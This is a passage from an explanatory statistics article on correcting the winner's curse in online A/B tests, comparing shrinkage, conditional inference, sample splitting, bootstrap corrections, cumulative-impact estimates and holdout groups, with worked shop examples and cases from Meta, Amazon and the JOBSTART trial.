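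If the file instead holds all the statistically significant results, good and bad, the estimates look too spread out. The analyst would put τ at about 1.2 and shrink the checkout page's estimate only to +0.97. This second mistake is harder to notice, because the estimates still move in the expected direction.

The best remedy is to record every test. When that is no longer possible, a selection model may help. As *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* explains, such a model combines a distribution of effects with a weight function, which gives the probability that a study with a particular effect or p-value appears in the file. Estimating both takes many studies. When there are only a few, *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* suggests fixing the weights in advance and checking how the answer changes under different assumptions about selection.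 This gives a range of answers but no single best estimate.

### Which tests are comparable?

Even a complete file can mix different programmes. Suppose two teams each run half of the shop's tests. One team's changes average +0.2 points and the other's −0.4, and within each team the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4. Their effects together have the same mean and spread as those in the example programme. A page that tested at +1.2 has an expected effect of +0.59 if it came from the stronger team and +0.22 if it came from the weaker one. The shared prior gives +0.55 for both, which is nearly right for the stronger team but much too high for the weaker one.

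Separate priors would fix this, but each would be estimated from half as many tests. If the shop also split its tests by product, country and season, each group would have only a few. A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate priors and a single shared one. It estimates each team's average and shrinks it toward the company-wide average, more strongly for teams with few tests.

The choice of comparison class can matter as much as the choice of method. If the shop had no records and used the Cochrane mixture as its prior, the checkout page's estimate would be +0.81, because very large effects are more common in medicine.

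#### When precision predicts the effect

The standard error may be related to the true effect. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) studies this with data on the economic mobility of children from low-income families in each American neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods with many such families have more precise estimates because the samples are larger, and they also tend to have lower mobility. Ordinary shrinkage pulls the noisy estimates toward the overall average, so it underestimates mobility in neighbourhoods with few low-income families, where it tends to be highest.

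The same thing could happen at the shop if it tested bold redesigns on few visitors and minor adjustments on many. Suppose a redesign has an estimated effect of +1.2 with a standard error of 1.0, and the true effects of redesigns have a mean of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected true effect of this redesign is then +0.56. Shrinking the estimate toward the whole programme's average of −0.1 would give only +0.16.

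Chen's method, CLOSE, first estimates how the mean and variance of the true effects change with the standard error. It uses this mean and variance to put all the estimates on a common scale, fits the shape of the prior nonparametrically, and converts the results back to the original scale. Each estimate therefore shrinks toward the average effect for tests of similar precision.

In simulations of 15 measures of mobility, CLOSE achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error for every measure. Conventional methods averaged 70% and sometimes achieved only 50%. When Chen used the estimates to select the most promising neighbourhoods, conventional shrinkage often did worse than no shrinkage.

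The Cochrane mixture instead assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio is independent of the standard error, which means that noisier trials have proportionally larger true effects. This is plausible if researchers run small trials when they expect large effects, but it would be a bad assumption for a shop that gives every page whatever traffic is available.

### Meta's hybrid shrinkage

Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, the method that Mudd and colleagues developed at Meta, tries to limit the damage from a wrong prior. It starts with a normal prior centred on zero, whose variance τ² comes from past experiments. It then multiplies that variance by a local factor, λ, for each experiment. In the version for routine use,

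λ = (x² + τ²)/(4τ²),

so the prior variance for a test with raw estimate x is (x² + τ²)/4. A large estimate widens its own prior and therefore shrinks less.

With τ and the standard error s both at 0.5 points, the method shrinks an estimate of +0.5 to +0.17, the checkout page's +1.2 to +0.75, and +3.0 to +2.71. It subtracts 4s²x/(x² + τ² + 4s²) from the estimate x, and this correction approaches zero as x becomes large. The results follow a curve similar to the fat-tailed Bing prior's, but they need only this one simple formula.

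Protecting strong results in this way leaves the launched pages' estimates too high when the normal prior is right. In the example programme, the correction is at most 0.45 points, but the launched pages' raw estimates are too high by 0.69 points on average. After hybrid shrinkage they would still be too high by about a quarter of a point on average, an error that ordinary shrinkage with the correct prior would remove.

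Mudd and colleagues' simulations show a similar trade-off. With a correct normal prior, ordinary shrinkage was best, and the hybrid method lost accuracy as the noise increased, though more slowly than the raw estimates did. They then broke the assumptions in three ways:

- When the true effects had a mean other than the assumed zero, ordinary shrinkage did better for small errors in the mean and the hybrid method for large ones.
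- When the true effects had very fat tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction. The hybrid method beat the raw estimates however fat the tails were.
- When launches depended on two correlated metrics but the analysis used only one, ordinary shrinkage corrected too much. The hybrid method had less bias, but its squared error was larger and its intervals were wider than necessary.

The researchers also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Measured against the repeats, the average absolute error was 21% lower for the hybrid estimates than for the raw estimates, and 12% lower for ordinary shrinkage. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, Mudd and colleagues report that the 90% intervals had 91% coverage for both kinds of shrinkage and 92% for the raw estimates. The repeats are good evidence that the hybrid estimates are more accurate, but they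 don't show that the hybrid intervals are better. The comparison left out fat-tailed priors and Tweedie's formula, which might have handled the outliers just as well.

### A decision with no precedents

A ministry that tests its first job-training scheme has no record of similar trials. It can use a very broad comparison class, such as all the trials in the Cochrane database, although both Bayesians and frequentists may object that one trial is not interchangeable with 23,747 others. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn acknowledge this objection and suggest using the database for calibration. The probability of success that the database implies is then a lower bound if the ministry has additional reasons for optimism, and an upper bound if it has reasons for pessimism.

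The ministry can also ask experts for a prior and check it with imaginary bets. *The Bet Test*, a post by Eppo, a company that sells testing software, proposes calculating the range that has a 50% chance of containing the true effect under the prior. Someone who believes the prior should find it hard to choose between betting that the effect is inside the range and betting that it is outside. In the post's example, the range runs from −18.8% to +25.2%, and the writer would bet on "inside" without hesitation, so the prior is too wide.

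Another approach is to find the prior at which the decision would change. Suppose the checkout page must add 0.8 points to cover its upkeep, and the shop has no past tests but its managers accept that the average effect of a change is −0.1 points. With a normal prior, the page's expected effect reaches 0.8 points only if τ is at least 0.75. About one change in 14 would then have to add a percentage point or more, compared with one in 72 if τ is 0.5. The managers can probably judge how often a new checkout page persuades at least one more visitor in every hundred to buy, even if they have no opinion about τ.

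## Can the estimate be corrected without a prior?

A team with no usable record of past tests can still correct a winner's estimate. It can measure the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it, or work out how much choosing the winner biased the estimate from the existing data. These methods are valid whatever the true effects are, but they usually give wider intervals and sometimes lead to worse choices.

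### Choosing on one part of the data

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen page again and use only the new result. If there is no time for a second test, the shop can randomly split the first test's data into halves A and B, as Deng and colleagues did at Microsoft to measure the bias. It then launches the page with the highest estimate in half A and reports that page's estimate from half B. The half B estimate stays unbiased only if the shop doesn't use it for a further choice, such as dropping the page if the result is disappointing.

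Splitting the data leaves less for choosing a treatment and less for estimating its effect. In the earlier example of two pages with true effects of +0.5 and 0 points, halving the data raises the chance of picking the worse page from 24% to 31% and the average regret from 0.12 to 0.15 points. The standard error of the reported estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.71 points.

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. If the two pages are equally good, the winner's raw estimate is too high by 0.28 points on average, but its typical error is 0.50 points, compared with 0.71 for the estimate from half B. With ten equally good pages, the bias is large enough to make the raw estimate less accurate, with a typical error of 0.82 points, compared with 0.71 for the estimate from half B.

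Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The analyst also chooses on half B and estimates on half A, then averages the two estimates. If both halves choose the same page, this average is exactly that page's raw estimate, so the whole correction comes from the cases in which the halves disagree. With two equally good pages, the halves agree half the time. The cross-fitted estimate averages +0.40 points when they agree and −0.40 when they disagree. The method is right on average, but when the halves agree, the estimate is probably still too high.

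Cross-fitting also estimates the effect of a page chosen on half the data, but the shop will want to launch the page that did best on all the data. With true effects of +0.5 and 0, the cross-fitted estimate averages 0.35 points, and the launched page's true effect averages 0.38. The cross-fitted estimate is therefore too low by about 0.03 points on average, while the raw estimate is too high by 0.22.

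### Conditioning on the win

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the winner's estimate without setting any data aside. The correction is based on how the estimate would vary across experiments in which the same treatment wins.

Suppose page 1 has the estimate x₁ and beats page 2, whose estimate is x₂. Both have standard error s and independent noise. Page 1 could win only with an estimate above x₂, so its winning estimates follow a normal distribution centred on its true effect θ₁, with everything below x₂ cut off. This is a truncated normal distribution. Among those winning estimates, the share that exceeds x₁ is

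[1 − Φ((x₁ − θ₁)/s)] / [1 − Φ((x₂ − θ₁)/s)].

The analyst tries different values of θ₁ and takes the one that makes this share one half as the corrected estimate. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning that among experiments won by page 1, it is too high as often as it is too low. The values that make the share 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of a 95% interval. The true effect of page 2 doesn't appear in the formula, so the analyst needs no assumption about it.

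If the checkout page tested at +1.2 and its rival at +0.7, the corrected estimate is +1.04. A page with a true effect of +1.04 would test above +0.7 about 75% of the time and above +1.2 about half as often (38%), so +1.2 is the median of its winning results. The table shows how the corrected estimate changes with the rival's estimate. The uncorrected interval runs from 0.22 to 2.18 in every row.

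| Rival's estimate | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid estimate | Hybrid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +1.18 | 0.01 to 2.18 | +1.19 | 0.03 to 2.19 |
| +0.7 | +1.04 | −0.77 to 2.17 | +1.04 | −0.25 to 2.19 |
| +0.95 | +0.66 | −2.55 to 2.10 | +0.67 | −0.30 to 2.13 |
| +1.1 | −0.45 | −8.05 to 1.93 | −0.09 | −0.31 to 1.96 |

The correction is tiny when the rival is far behind, but the conditional interval becomes absurdly wide when the two pages nearly tie. In the last row, its lower end would mean that the page drives away four fifths of the shop's buyers. A page that bad would almost never test above +1.1, but if it did, the margin would almost certainly be very small, so a narrow win is compatible with almost any negative effect. Andrews and colleagues note that, by a theorem of Kivaranovic and Leeb, these intervals have infinite expected length.

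Their hybrid method starts with a wide interval, here −0.31 to 2.71, that would hold for both pages at once with 99.5% probability. It then repeats the conditional calculation with the added condition that the true effect lies inside this interval, so the hybrid interval can never extend beyond it. The method also adjusts the percentages to keep the total error rate within 5%. The hybrid estimate is no longer exactly median-unbiased, but the probability that it is too high stays within 0.25 percentage points of 50%.

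The hybrid method also has a weaker guarantee. A conditional 95% interval contains the true value in at least 95% of the experiments that page 1 wins, and the same holds for page 2. A hybrid interval contains it in at least 95% of all experiments, but the percentage may be lower among those that a particular page wins. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default, since the weaker guarantee is enough for a shop that wants reliable forecasts for whatever it launches. The stronger guarantee matters when people will hear about only some winners, for example when a drug company publishes a trial only if its own drug came first.

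Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, try to keep the conditional guarantee without the huge intervals. Their method adds a little randomness to the choice, so the treatment with the highest score is the most likely to be chosen, but another can be chosen instead. The experimenter decides beforehand how much measured performance to risk. Because the analyst knows the selection probabilities exactly, the calculation no longer depends on a sharp cutoff at the rival's estimate. In their first simulated example, ordinary conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones, and the randomized choice was nearly as good as always picking the top scorers. A manager may still find it hard to accept launching the page with the second-highest score because of a random draw.

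### A training programme that failed to replicate

Andrews and colleagues tried their methods on JOBSTART, a randomized trial of education, job training and placement for American high-school dropouts, which ran from 1985 to 1988 at 13 sites. At 12 of them, the estimated effects on earnings were statistically insignificant, ranging from −$1,417 to +$2,093. At the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, people in the programme earned $6,547 more than the control group over the third and fourth years after random assignment combined. MIT News' *How to avoid a "winner's curse" for social programs* mistakenly describes this as an annual gain.

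The US Department of Labor then had the San Jose model tested at 12 other sites. Over the same two years, participants there earned $1,135 less than their control group.

This looks like a clear case of the winner's curse. Andrews and colleagues simulated trials with the same standard errors and a plausible spread of true effects. The winning site's raw estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, by a median of almost $2,000, and its 95% interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. Using only half the data to choose the site would have lowered the chosen site's average true effect by $514, or more than a quarter.

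For the actual data, however, the corrections changed almost nothing.

| Method | Effect in San Jose | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | $6,547 | $3,615 to $9,479 |
| Conditional | $6,544 | $3,485 to $9,478 |
| Hybrid | $6,545 | $3,420 to $9,538 |
| Simultaneous | $6,547 | $2,232 to $10,862 |

San Jose's estimate was $4,454 higher than that of the next-best site, Atlanta, a gap about three times the standard error of San Jose's estimate. A site with a true effect near $6,500 would have beaten Atlanta's result almost every time, so it would not have needed a lucky estimate to be chosen.

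Andrews and colleagues also calculated what the replication should have found if the San Jose effect had carried over. The hybrid forecast ran from $2,531 to $10,529 for all 12 sites, and from $520 to $12,556 for the four that followed the San Jose model closely. Those four sites recorded −$1,556, so the winner's curse can't explain the failure by itself. A separate randomized trial had also found large gains in San Jose, where the centre had close links with local employers that the other sites may not have been able to copy.

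The weak point is that Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors, because the original report didn't publish them. They calculate that the true standard errors would have to be at least 1.72 times as large as the reconstructed ones to change the conclusion. But the San Jose result would then not have been significant at the 1% level, and the original report said it was.

Corrections matter more when the best-performing treatment is less clearly ahead of the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Inference on Winners* (2019), examined an experiment that offered to match people's donations to charity. The corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the lower end of the usual confidence interval.

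### Covering every candidate at once

The simultaneous interval in the JOBSTART table comes from an older and simpler approach. If several treatments are equally good and their noise is independent, the usual 95% interval for the winner contains its true effect 95% of the time with two treatments, 78% with ten and only 28% with fifty. A simultaneous method widens all the intervals until there is a 95% probability that they all contain their true effects. The winner's interval is one of them, so it contains the winner's true effect at least 95% of the time.

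The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% error rate equally among the treatments. With independent noise, the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors grows to about 2.24 for two treatments, 2.80 for ten and 3.28 for fifty. If the checkout page was the best of ten, its interval would run from −0.20 to +2.60.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how the shop made its choice. The manager could look at all ten results and pick a page for its colour, and the interval would still be valid, whereas the conditional method requires an exact rule for choosing the winner. But a simultaneous interval is still centred on the inflated raw estimate, so it doesn't improve the manager's forecast. It also allows for all ten candidates, even if nine had no chance of winning.

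Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, address this last problem with what they call the zoom correction. In its simpler form, the analyst finds the lower end of the interval as follows:

1. Calculate the Bonferroni margin for all the candidates.
2. If the worst candidate trails the winner by more than four times this margin, drop it, and deduct a small amount from the 5% error budget to cover the risk in doing so.
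3. Recalculate the margin for the remaining candidates and look at the next-worst one.
4. Stop when a candidate is too close to drop, and use the current margin.

For the upper end, a candidate only needs to trail by twice the margin, so the interval may extend less far above the estimate than below it. When one treatment is far ahead of all the others, the interval approaches the usual uncorrected one. The noise doesn't have to be normal or independent between treatments. The interval also contains the true effect of the best treatment, whichever that is, with at least 95% probability.

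In the example programme, the zoom correction would hardly ever help. The Bonferroni margin for ten pages is 1.40 points, so a page would have to trail by 5.6 points before the analyst could ignore it at the lower end, but the best and worst of ten estimates typically differ by only about 2.2 points. The method is more useful when the candidates differ by many standard errors, as they may in a very large test.

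A shop that launches every page above a threshold often has several winners and needs an interval for each. Methods designed for one winner either don't apply or give intervals that are too wide, so *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (2024) proposes a two-step method.

### Resampling the experiment

The bootstrap estimates the bias by simulating repeats of the experiment. For each repeat, a computer draws visitors at random from the existing data, with replacement, and picks the page with the highest estimate. It records how far this estimate exceeds the same page's estimate in the original data. The average excess over a few hundred repeats estimates the winner's curse, and the analyst subtracts it from the original winner's estimate.

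The simulated repeats use the measured gap between the pages as the true gap, which makes the correction too small when the pages are equally good. Two equally good pages almost always show some gap by chance, and the winner's curse is smaller when the gap is larger. For two equally good pages in the shop's test, the true bias is 0.28 points, but the bootstrap correction averages only 0.20. With more visitors, the chance gap shrinks in proportion to the noise, so the bootstrap still removes only about 71% of the bias.

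Statisticians have developed versions that avoid the problem in very large samples. Some draw fewer visitors for each repeat, and others treat the pages as tied if their estimates are close. The analyst has to choose how many visitors to draw or how close counts as tied, and Berman and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on this choice. When each repeat drew too few visitors, the corrected estimates were too low.

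### Which method for which purpose?

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants. They judged each method on seven targets: its regret, and the bias, squared error and interval coverage of its estimates, measured once against the launched treatment's true effect and once against the best treatment's. The table gives their recommendations for five of these, with the difference between the treatments in standard deviations of the outcome (Cohen's d).

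| True difference | Least bias, launched treatment | Least bias, best treatment | Most reliable intervals | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | Raw estimate |
| 0.8 | Raw estimate | Raw estimate | Raw estimate | Raw estimate |

No method is best in every case. Shrinkage and the bootstrap did well on squared error when the treatments were nearly tied, but the raw estimate compared better as the difference grew. The raw estimate does best when the treatments differ greatly, because there is little bias left to remove and a correction mainly adds noise. The shop gets the lowest regret by always choosing the treatment using the raw estimates from all the data.

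An online shop should use this table by comparing the gap between its pages with the gap's standard error, rather than by looking up its own Cohen's d. A difference of half a point in the purchase rate is only about 0.02 standard deviations, but the shop has thousands of visitors rather than a hundred. With 100 participants, a d of 0.2 is one standard error and a d of 0.8 is four. Two of the shop's new pages that differ by half a point are 0.7 standard errors apart, so they belong with the small differences, where a correction is worth making.

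Berman and colleagues also simulated tests like those on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, with 5,700 visitors and two to ten versions, 82% of which had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap matched it as the number grew. Choosing by the raw estimates again gave the lowest regret.

#### The adaptive empirical likelihood interval

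The same paper proposes an interval that doesn't assume a normal distribution. To test whether the better treatment's true average could be some value t, the analyst gives the observed outcomes unequal weights so that the higher of the two weighted averages equals t. If mild reweighting is enough, t stays in the interval.

It is hard to decide how much reweighting counts as mild. The standard cutoff is correct when the treatments clearly differ, but it makes the interval too narrow when they are tied. The cutoff that is correct for a tie makes the interval too wide otherwise. The adaptive method first checks whether the two averages are within 1.1 × √(2 log log N) standard errors of each other, where N is the number of participants, and uses the cutoff for a tie if they are.

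In the original test of the new checkout page against the old one, this margin is about 1.2 points, almost equal to the measured gap, so a few purchases could decide which cutoff applies. A wrong decision does limited harm because it changes only the cutoff, but in some of the bootstrap methods a similar check determines the whole distribution the computer draws from.

For any fixed pair of true averages, the coverage of this interval approaches 95% as the sample grows. The hybrid method has a stronger property called uniform validity, meaning that a large enough sample makes it reliable for every possible gap, including very small ones. Andrews and colleagues advise caution about any correction that lacks this property. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that their correction lacks it and rely on the correction's performance in simulations. With yes-or-no outcomes and few participants, their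 interval stayed close to 95% coverage, while the hybrid and sample-splitting intervals fell short.

### What a prior would have added

The conditional method also works with a launch threshold, which takes the place of the rival's estimate. With the shop's threshold of +0.98, the conditional estimates can be very different from the shrunk ones.

| Raw estimate | Conditional estimate | Shrunk estimate |
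|---|---|---|
| +1.00 | −7.6 | +0.45 |
| +1.20 | +0.56 | +0.55 |
| +1.60 | +1.51 | +0.75 |

The close agreement at +1.2 is a coincidence, and even there the intervals differ greatly. The conditional interval runs from −3.04 to +2.09, and the posterior interval runs from −0.14 to +1.24.

The conditional estimates would be too high half the time and too low half the time, however good or bad the page. But the method doesn't account for which effects are plausible. The estimate in the last row is +1.51 because a page that good could easily have tested at +1.6, although fewer than one in 1,500 of the shop's changes are that good. The estimate in the first row is −7.6 because a page that bad, if it passed, would pass by a very small margin, although the shop has almost certainly never built one. If the shop knows its prior, the shrunk estimates are much better forecasts for these particular pages.

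The JOBSTART result looks less secure with a prior too. A normal prior fitted to the 13 estimates puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about $1,160. Shrinkage then cuts the San Jose estimate from $6,547 to about $2,950. If that were the true effect, the result at the four faithful replication sites would no longer be very surprising, though the result at all 12 sites still would be.

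But this prior depends almost entirely on San Jose's estimate. The other 12 estimates vary less than expected from noise alone, so without San Jose there would be no evidence that the sites differed. San Jose also succeeded in a separate trial, which suggests that the normal prior shrinks its estimate too far.

Andrews and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations based on the income mobility of children in American neighbourhoods. In each of the 50 largest metropolitan areas, they selected the top third of neighbourhoods by estimated mobility. Empirical Bayes with a normal prior usually came closest to the true average mobility of the selected neighbourhoods, but its 95% intervals were far too narrow because the true effects weren't normally distributed. The share of these intervals that contained the true value ranged from less than 1% in some areas to just over 80% in others,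 while the hybrid intervals had close to 95% coverage in every area.

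## How much did all the launched changes deliver together?

Companies often want a single figure for what a year of launches was worth. Finance uses it in forecasts, and senior managers use it to decide which teams get more money. The obvious method is to add up the raw estimates for every launched change. Martini, who worked at LinkedIn before joining the testing company Eppo, says the sum usually looks implausibly large and the business never grows by that much.

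In the earlier example of 100 tests at the shop, the raw estimates for the launched pages add up to 8.2 points, but their true effects add up to only 3.8. The extra 4.4 points would cancel out only if the shop also counted the tests it rejected.

Running more tests doesn't remove the overestimate. The random error in the total grows with the square root of the number of launches, but the excess caused by selection grows in proportion to that number. As launches accumulate, the raw total therefore looks more reliable but stays too high by the same percentage.

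### Subtracting the expected excess

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction at Airbnb that needs no prior. Take a page with true effect θ, standard error s and launch threshold c, and let a = (c − θ)/s. If the page passes, noise has raised its estimate by s · φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) on average, as derived earlier. It passes with probability 1 − Φ(a). Multiplying the two gives s · φ(a), the amount the page is expected to add to the excess before anyone knows its result. Summing over every test, launched or not, gives

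expected excess = Σ sᵢ · φ((cᵢ − θᵢ)/sᵢ).

The true effects are unknown, so Lee and Shen put the raw estimates in their place:

corrected total = (sum of xᵢ over launched tests) − (sum of sᵢ · φ((cᵢ − xᵢ)/sᵢ) over all tests).

They use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval. The table applies the formula to five invented tests, each with the shop's usual standard error of 0.5 and threshold of 0.98.

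| Raw estimate | Launched? | Added to the total | Deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.20 | Yes | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| +1.05 | Yes | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| +0.80 | No | 0 | 0.19 |
| +0.10 | No | 0 | 0.04 |
| −0.60 | No | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 2.25 | 0.61 |

The corrected total is 1.64 points. More than a third of the deduction comes from pages the shop rejected, because the formula estimates the average excess over many repetitions of the whole programme. The page that tested at +0.80 would pass in some of those repetitions, usually when noise raised its result. For the same reason, an analyst can't divide the total correction among the launches to get an estimate for each one.

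Using raw estimates in place of the true effects introduces another error. Raw estimates are more spread out than true effects, so in the example programme too many pages appear to be close to the threshold. The average deduction for 100 tests is 5.3 points instead of 4.4, which leaves a corrected total of 2.9 when the true total is 3.8. This is still much closer than the uncorrected total of 8.2. In a programme where most true effects are close to the threshold, the formula deducts too little.

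An analyst can avoid this error if all tests have the same standard error and threshold. The expected excess then equals s² times the expected number of raw estimates per percentage point at the threshold. For the shop, this is 0.25 × 17.6 = 4.4 points. To estimate it from the data, an analyst could count the raw estimates between 0.73 and 1.23, double the count because the range is half a point wide, and multiply by 0.25. But only about nine of the 100 estimates would fall in that range, so the result would be noisy.

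A reader of Gelman's blog doubted that Airbnb's correction worked very well. Gelman replied in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, where he recommended a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of all the tests and the distribution they come from at the same time.

### Adding up the shrunk estimates

*Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (Kessler, 2024) estimates the total effect of features launched after tests at Amazon by adding up their posterior means, using a normal prior. If the tests are independent, the posterior variances also add up, so the 95% interval is the estimated total plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the summed variances. Like the individual posterior means, the total is unbiased when the prior is correct.

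The next table shows average results for the shop's 100 tests, including what happens if the analyst gets the spread of the true effects wrong by a factor of two. The true effects of the launched pages total 3.8 points.

| Method | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 8.2 | 5.7 to 10.6 |
| Shrinkage, correct prior (τ = 0.5) | 3.8 | 2.0 to 5.5 |
| Shrinkage, τ assumed to be 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.0 to 2.2 |
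| Shrinkage, τ assumed to be 1.0 | 6.4 | 4.2 to 8.6 |

A wrong prior matters more for this total than for a forecast for one page, where the error it causes is small compared with the remaining uncertainty. In the total, the errors for all the launches go in the same direction, and both intervals from the wrong priors miss the true value. Kessler's formula doesn't widen the interval to allow for this, because it treats the prior's mean and variance as known.

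Kessler therefore used simulations to see how wrong the prior could be before shrinkage stopped helping. The simulations used standard errors from past Amazon tests and drew true effects from distributions that had fatter tails than the assumed prior, or a spread between a third and three times as large. The raw total was too high in every case. The shrunk total was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it was less biased than the raw total unless the true spread was more than twice the assumed one. Its intervals also had better coverage than the raw total's, with the same exception.

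A company can also check its prior against its own record. Mudd and colleagues recommend predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates new sets of estimates from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. With the example programme's prior, about six of 100 tests should pass the threshold. If 15 passed, the analyst should doubt the prior, because that many would pass in only about one simulated year in 600.

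These checks work poorly with few tests. *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, by Goetz-Weiss and Cai, describes a Datadog tool that adds up shrunk estimates from as few as five experiments. Since even 20 tests give only a rough idea of how far to shrink, a total based on five would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

*Estimating the returns from an experimentation program* (Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible version built at Netflix. According to Mudd and colleagues, it uses a hierarchical model in which groups of experiments sit inside larger groups. The model allows for differences between groups but takes much more computing.

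### Who gets the credit?

Kessler applied both methods to Amazon's 2023 tests, assuming for simplicity that every launch followed the same criteria. The shrunk total for an engagement metric was 41% of the raw total. The correction also changed how the product groups compared. The table shows five of the 12 groups, with all figures as percentages of the raw company-wide total. The last column shows what each group's total would be if Amazon cut every raw figure to 41% of its value.

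| Product group | Raw | Shrunk | Uniform discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 12 | 32.4 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| All twelve | 100 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

On the raw figures, group 7 is sixth and slightly behind group 8. After shrinkage, it is third and more than 50% ahead of group 8. Kessler worries that a company that allocates resources by raw totals will send too much to groups like group 3 and too little to groups like group 7. A uniform discount corrects the company's total but not the allocation, because each group keeps the same share of the total.

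The reason is that noise inflates some teams' results more than others'. Suppose two of the shop's teams each launch a page that tested at +1.2, one with a standard error of 0.25 and the other with 0.5. The pages' expected effects are +0.94 and +0.55. A uniform discount that gets the total right credits each team with 0.75, which is about 0.2 points too little for the team with the more precise test and 0.2 too much for the other.

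Kessler had no independent measurement to confirm the shrunk figures and used one prior for the whole company. If group 3's ideas really were better than average, the method would have shrunk that group's results too much.

#### When rewards depend on launches

Raw totals can also change how teams behave. In *Bayesian Experimentation with Spike-and-Slab Priors*, slides from a talk about testing at Meta, Biswas warns that if performance reviews depend on launches and significant results, teams have an incentive to repeat a test until it reaches significance. They can also check the results daily and stop when they look good, or track many metrics and report only the significant ones. A uniform discount doesn't discourage this, since a team can make up for it by running more tests, including poor ones.

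Biswas proposes to shrink each result according to its own standard error, so that teams gain by running precise tests. This helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to test worthless ideas. If one of the shop's teams tests 100 pages that all do nothing, on average 2.5 of them pass the threshold, with raw estimates that add up to 2.9 points. After shrinkage with the shop-wide prior, the team still gets credit for 1.3 points, the same as with a uniform discount, because all the tests have the same standard error.

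A separate prior for each team would expose the problem, because this team's estimates vary no more than they would from noise alone. Biswas is wary of team-level priors, because new teams have no record, companies reorganise, and heavy shrinkage may demoralise people. The company could instead calculate the expected excess from the density of all the team's estimates at the threshold, and deduct it from the team's total. The team's credit would then average zero, because each worthless test would add as much to the expected deduction as to the expected raw total. The deduction for any single year would be noisy, though, and could leave a good team with less credit than it deserved.

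### Keeping some users off every launch

A company can measure the total effect of its launched features with a holdout, a random group of users who get none of them. In the design that Goetz-Weiss and Cai describe, 1–5% of users form the holdout and another 1–5% receive only the features that the company decides to launch. The company runs its ordinary tests on everyone else. After a quarter or more, the difference between the two small groups gives an unbiased estimate of the combined effect, as long as the company reports it whether or not it looks good.

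Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluations* describes a variation with a single held-back group. At the end of the quarter, Spotify gives half of the group all the changes shipped in that time and keeps the other half as the control. It advises teams to include even changes that seem too small to matter. Users in the treated half get three months of changes at once, so a short test may mostly measure their initial reaction.

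GrowthBook, another testing company, compares the holdout with a sample of ordinary users, who have also been through the period's failed experiments. This measures the effect of the whole programme, including any harm from abandoned tests, so the result can be lower than the value of the launched changes alone.

#### How noisy is a holdout?

A holdout estimate has sampling noise from only one comparison, whereas a sum of six launches has noise from six. If the shop puts 10,000 visitors in each group and the launches add 3.8 points to a purchase rate of 10%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.46 points, and the 95% interval would typically run from about 2.9 to 4.7 points. That interval is narrower than the one from shrinkage, and it doesn't depend on a prior.

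If the total effect of the launches were only 0.2 points, the same holdout would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, too wide to show whether the year's work had helped. Detecting 0.2 points with 80% power would take more than 350,000 visitors in each group. GrowthBook reports that product teams at Facebook and X held back 5% of traffic or less for six months at a time. That gives a very large sample at companies of that size, but not at most others.

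#### What it costs

Users in the holdout miss the improvements. In the shop's case, 10,000 visitors who never see the new pages make about 380 fewer purchases. A larger holdout also leaves fewer users for ordinary tests, which makes those tests noisier. Engineers have to keep the old version working until the holdout ends. The company must also set up the holdout before the launches, so it can't start one now to value last year's launches.

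*SQR* (2018), a paper on releasing features in stages, found that teams often leave long-term holdouts running and eventually end them without learning anything. It recommends holdouts only for a clear purpose, such as measuring a feature that users take time to discover, or one whose measured effect is so large that it will enter the financial forecast. A short test is likely to mislead in these cases. However, *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less, and reports that companies usually extrapolate from such tests to the long term.

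#### What it can't show

A holdout measures the total effect of the launches, but not how much each team or launch contributed. It also compares the current product with an increasingly outdated one. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023) points out that for marketing messages, this comparison measures the benefit of sending messages over never sending any. A manager who wants to know whether the latest change improved on last month's version needs a different control group.

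On social networks, a holdout can affect people outside it. Some features, such as better video calls, work only if both people have them. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers designs in which any connection to a held-back user lacks the feature. Holding back 10% of users at random would then disable the feature on about 10% of everyone else's connections, and tests on those users would understate its effect unless the analyst corrected for this.

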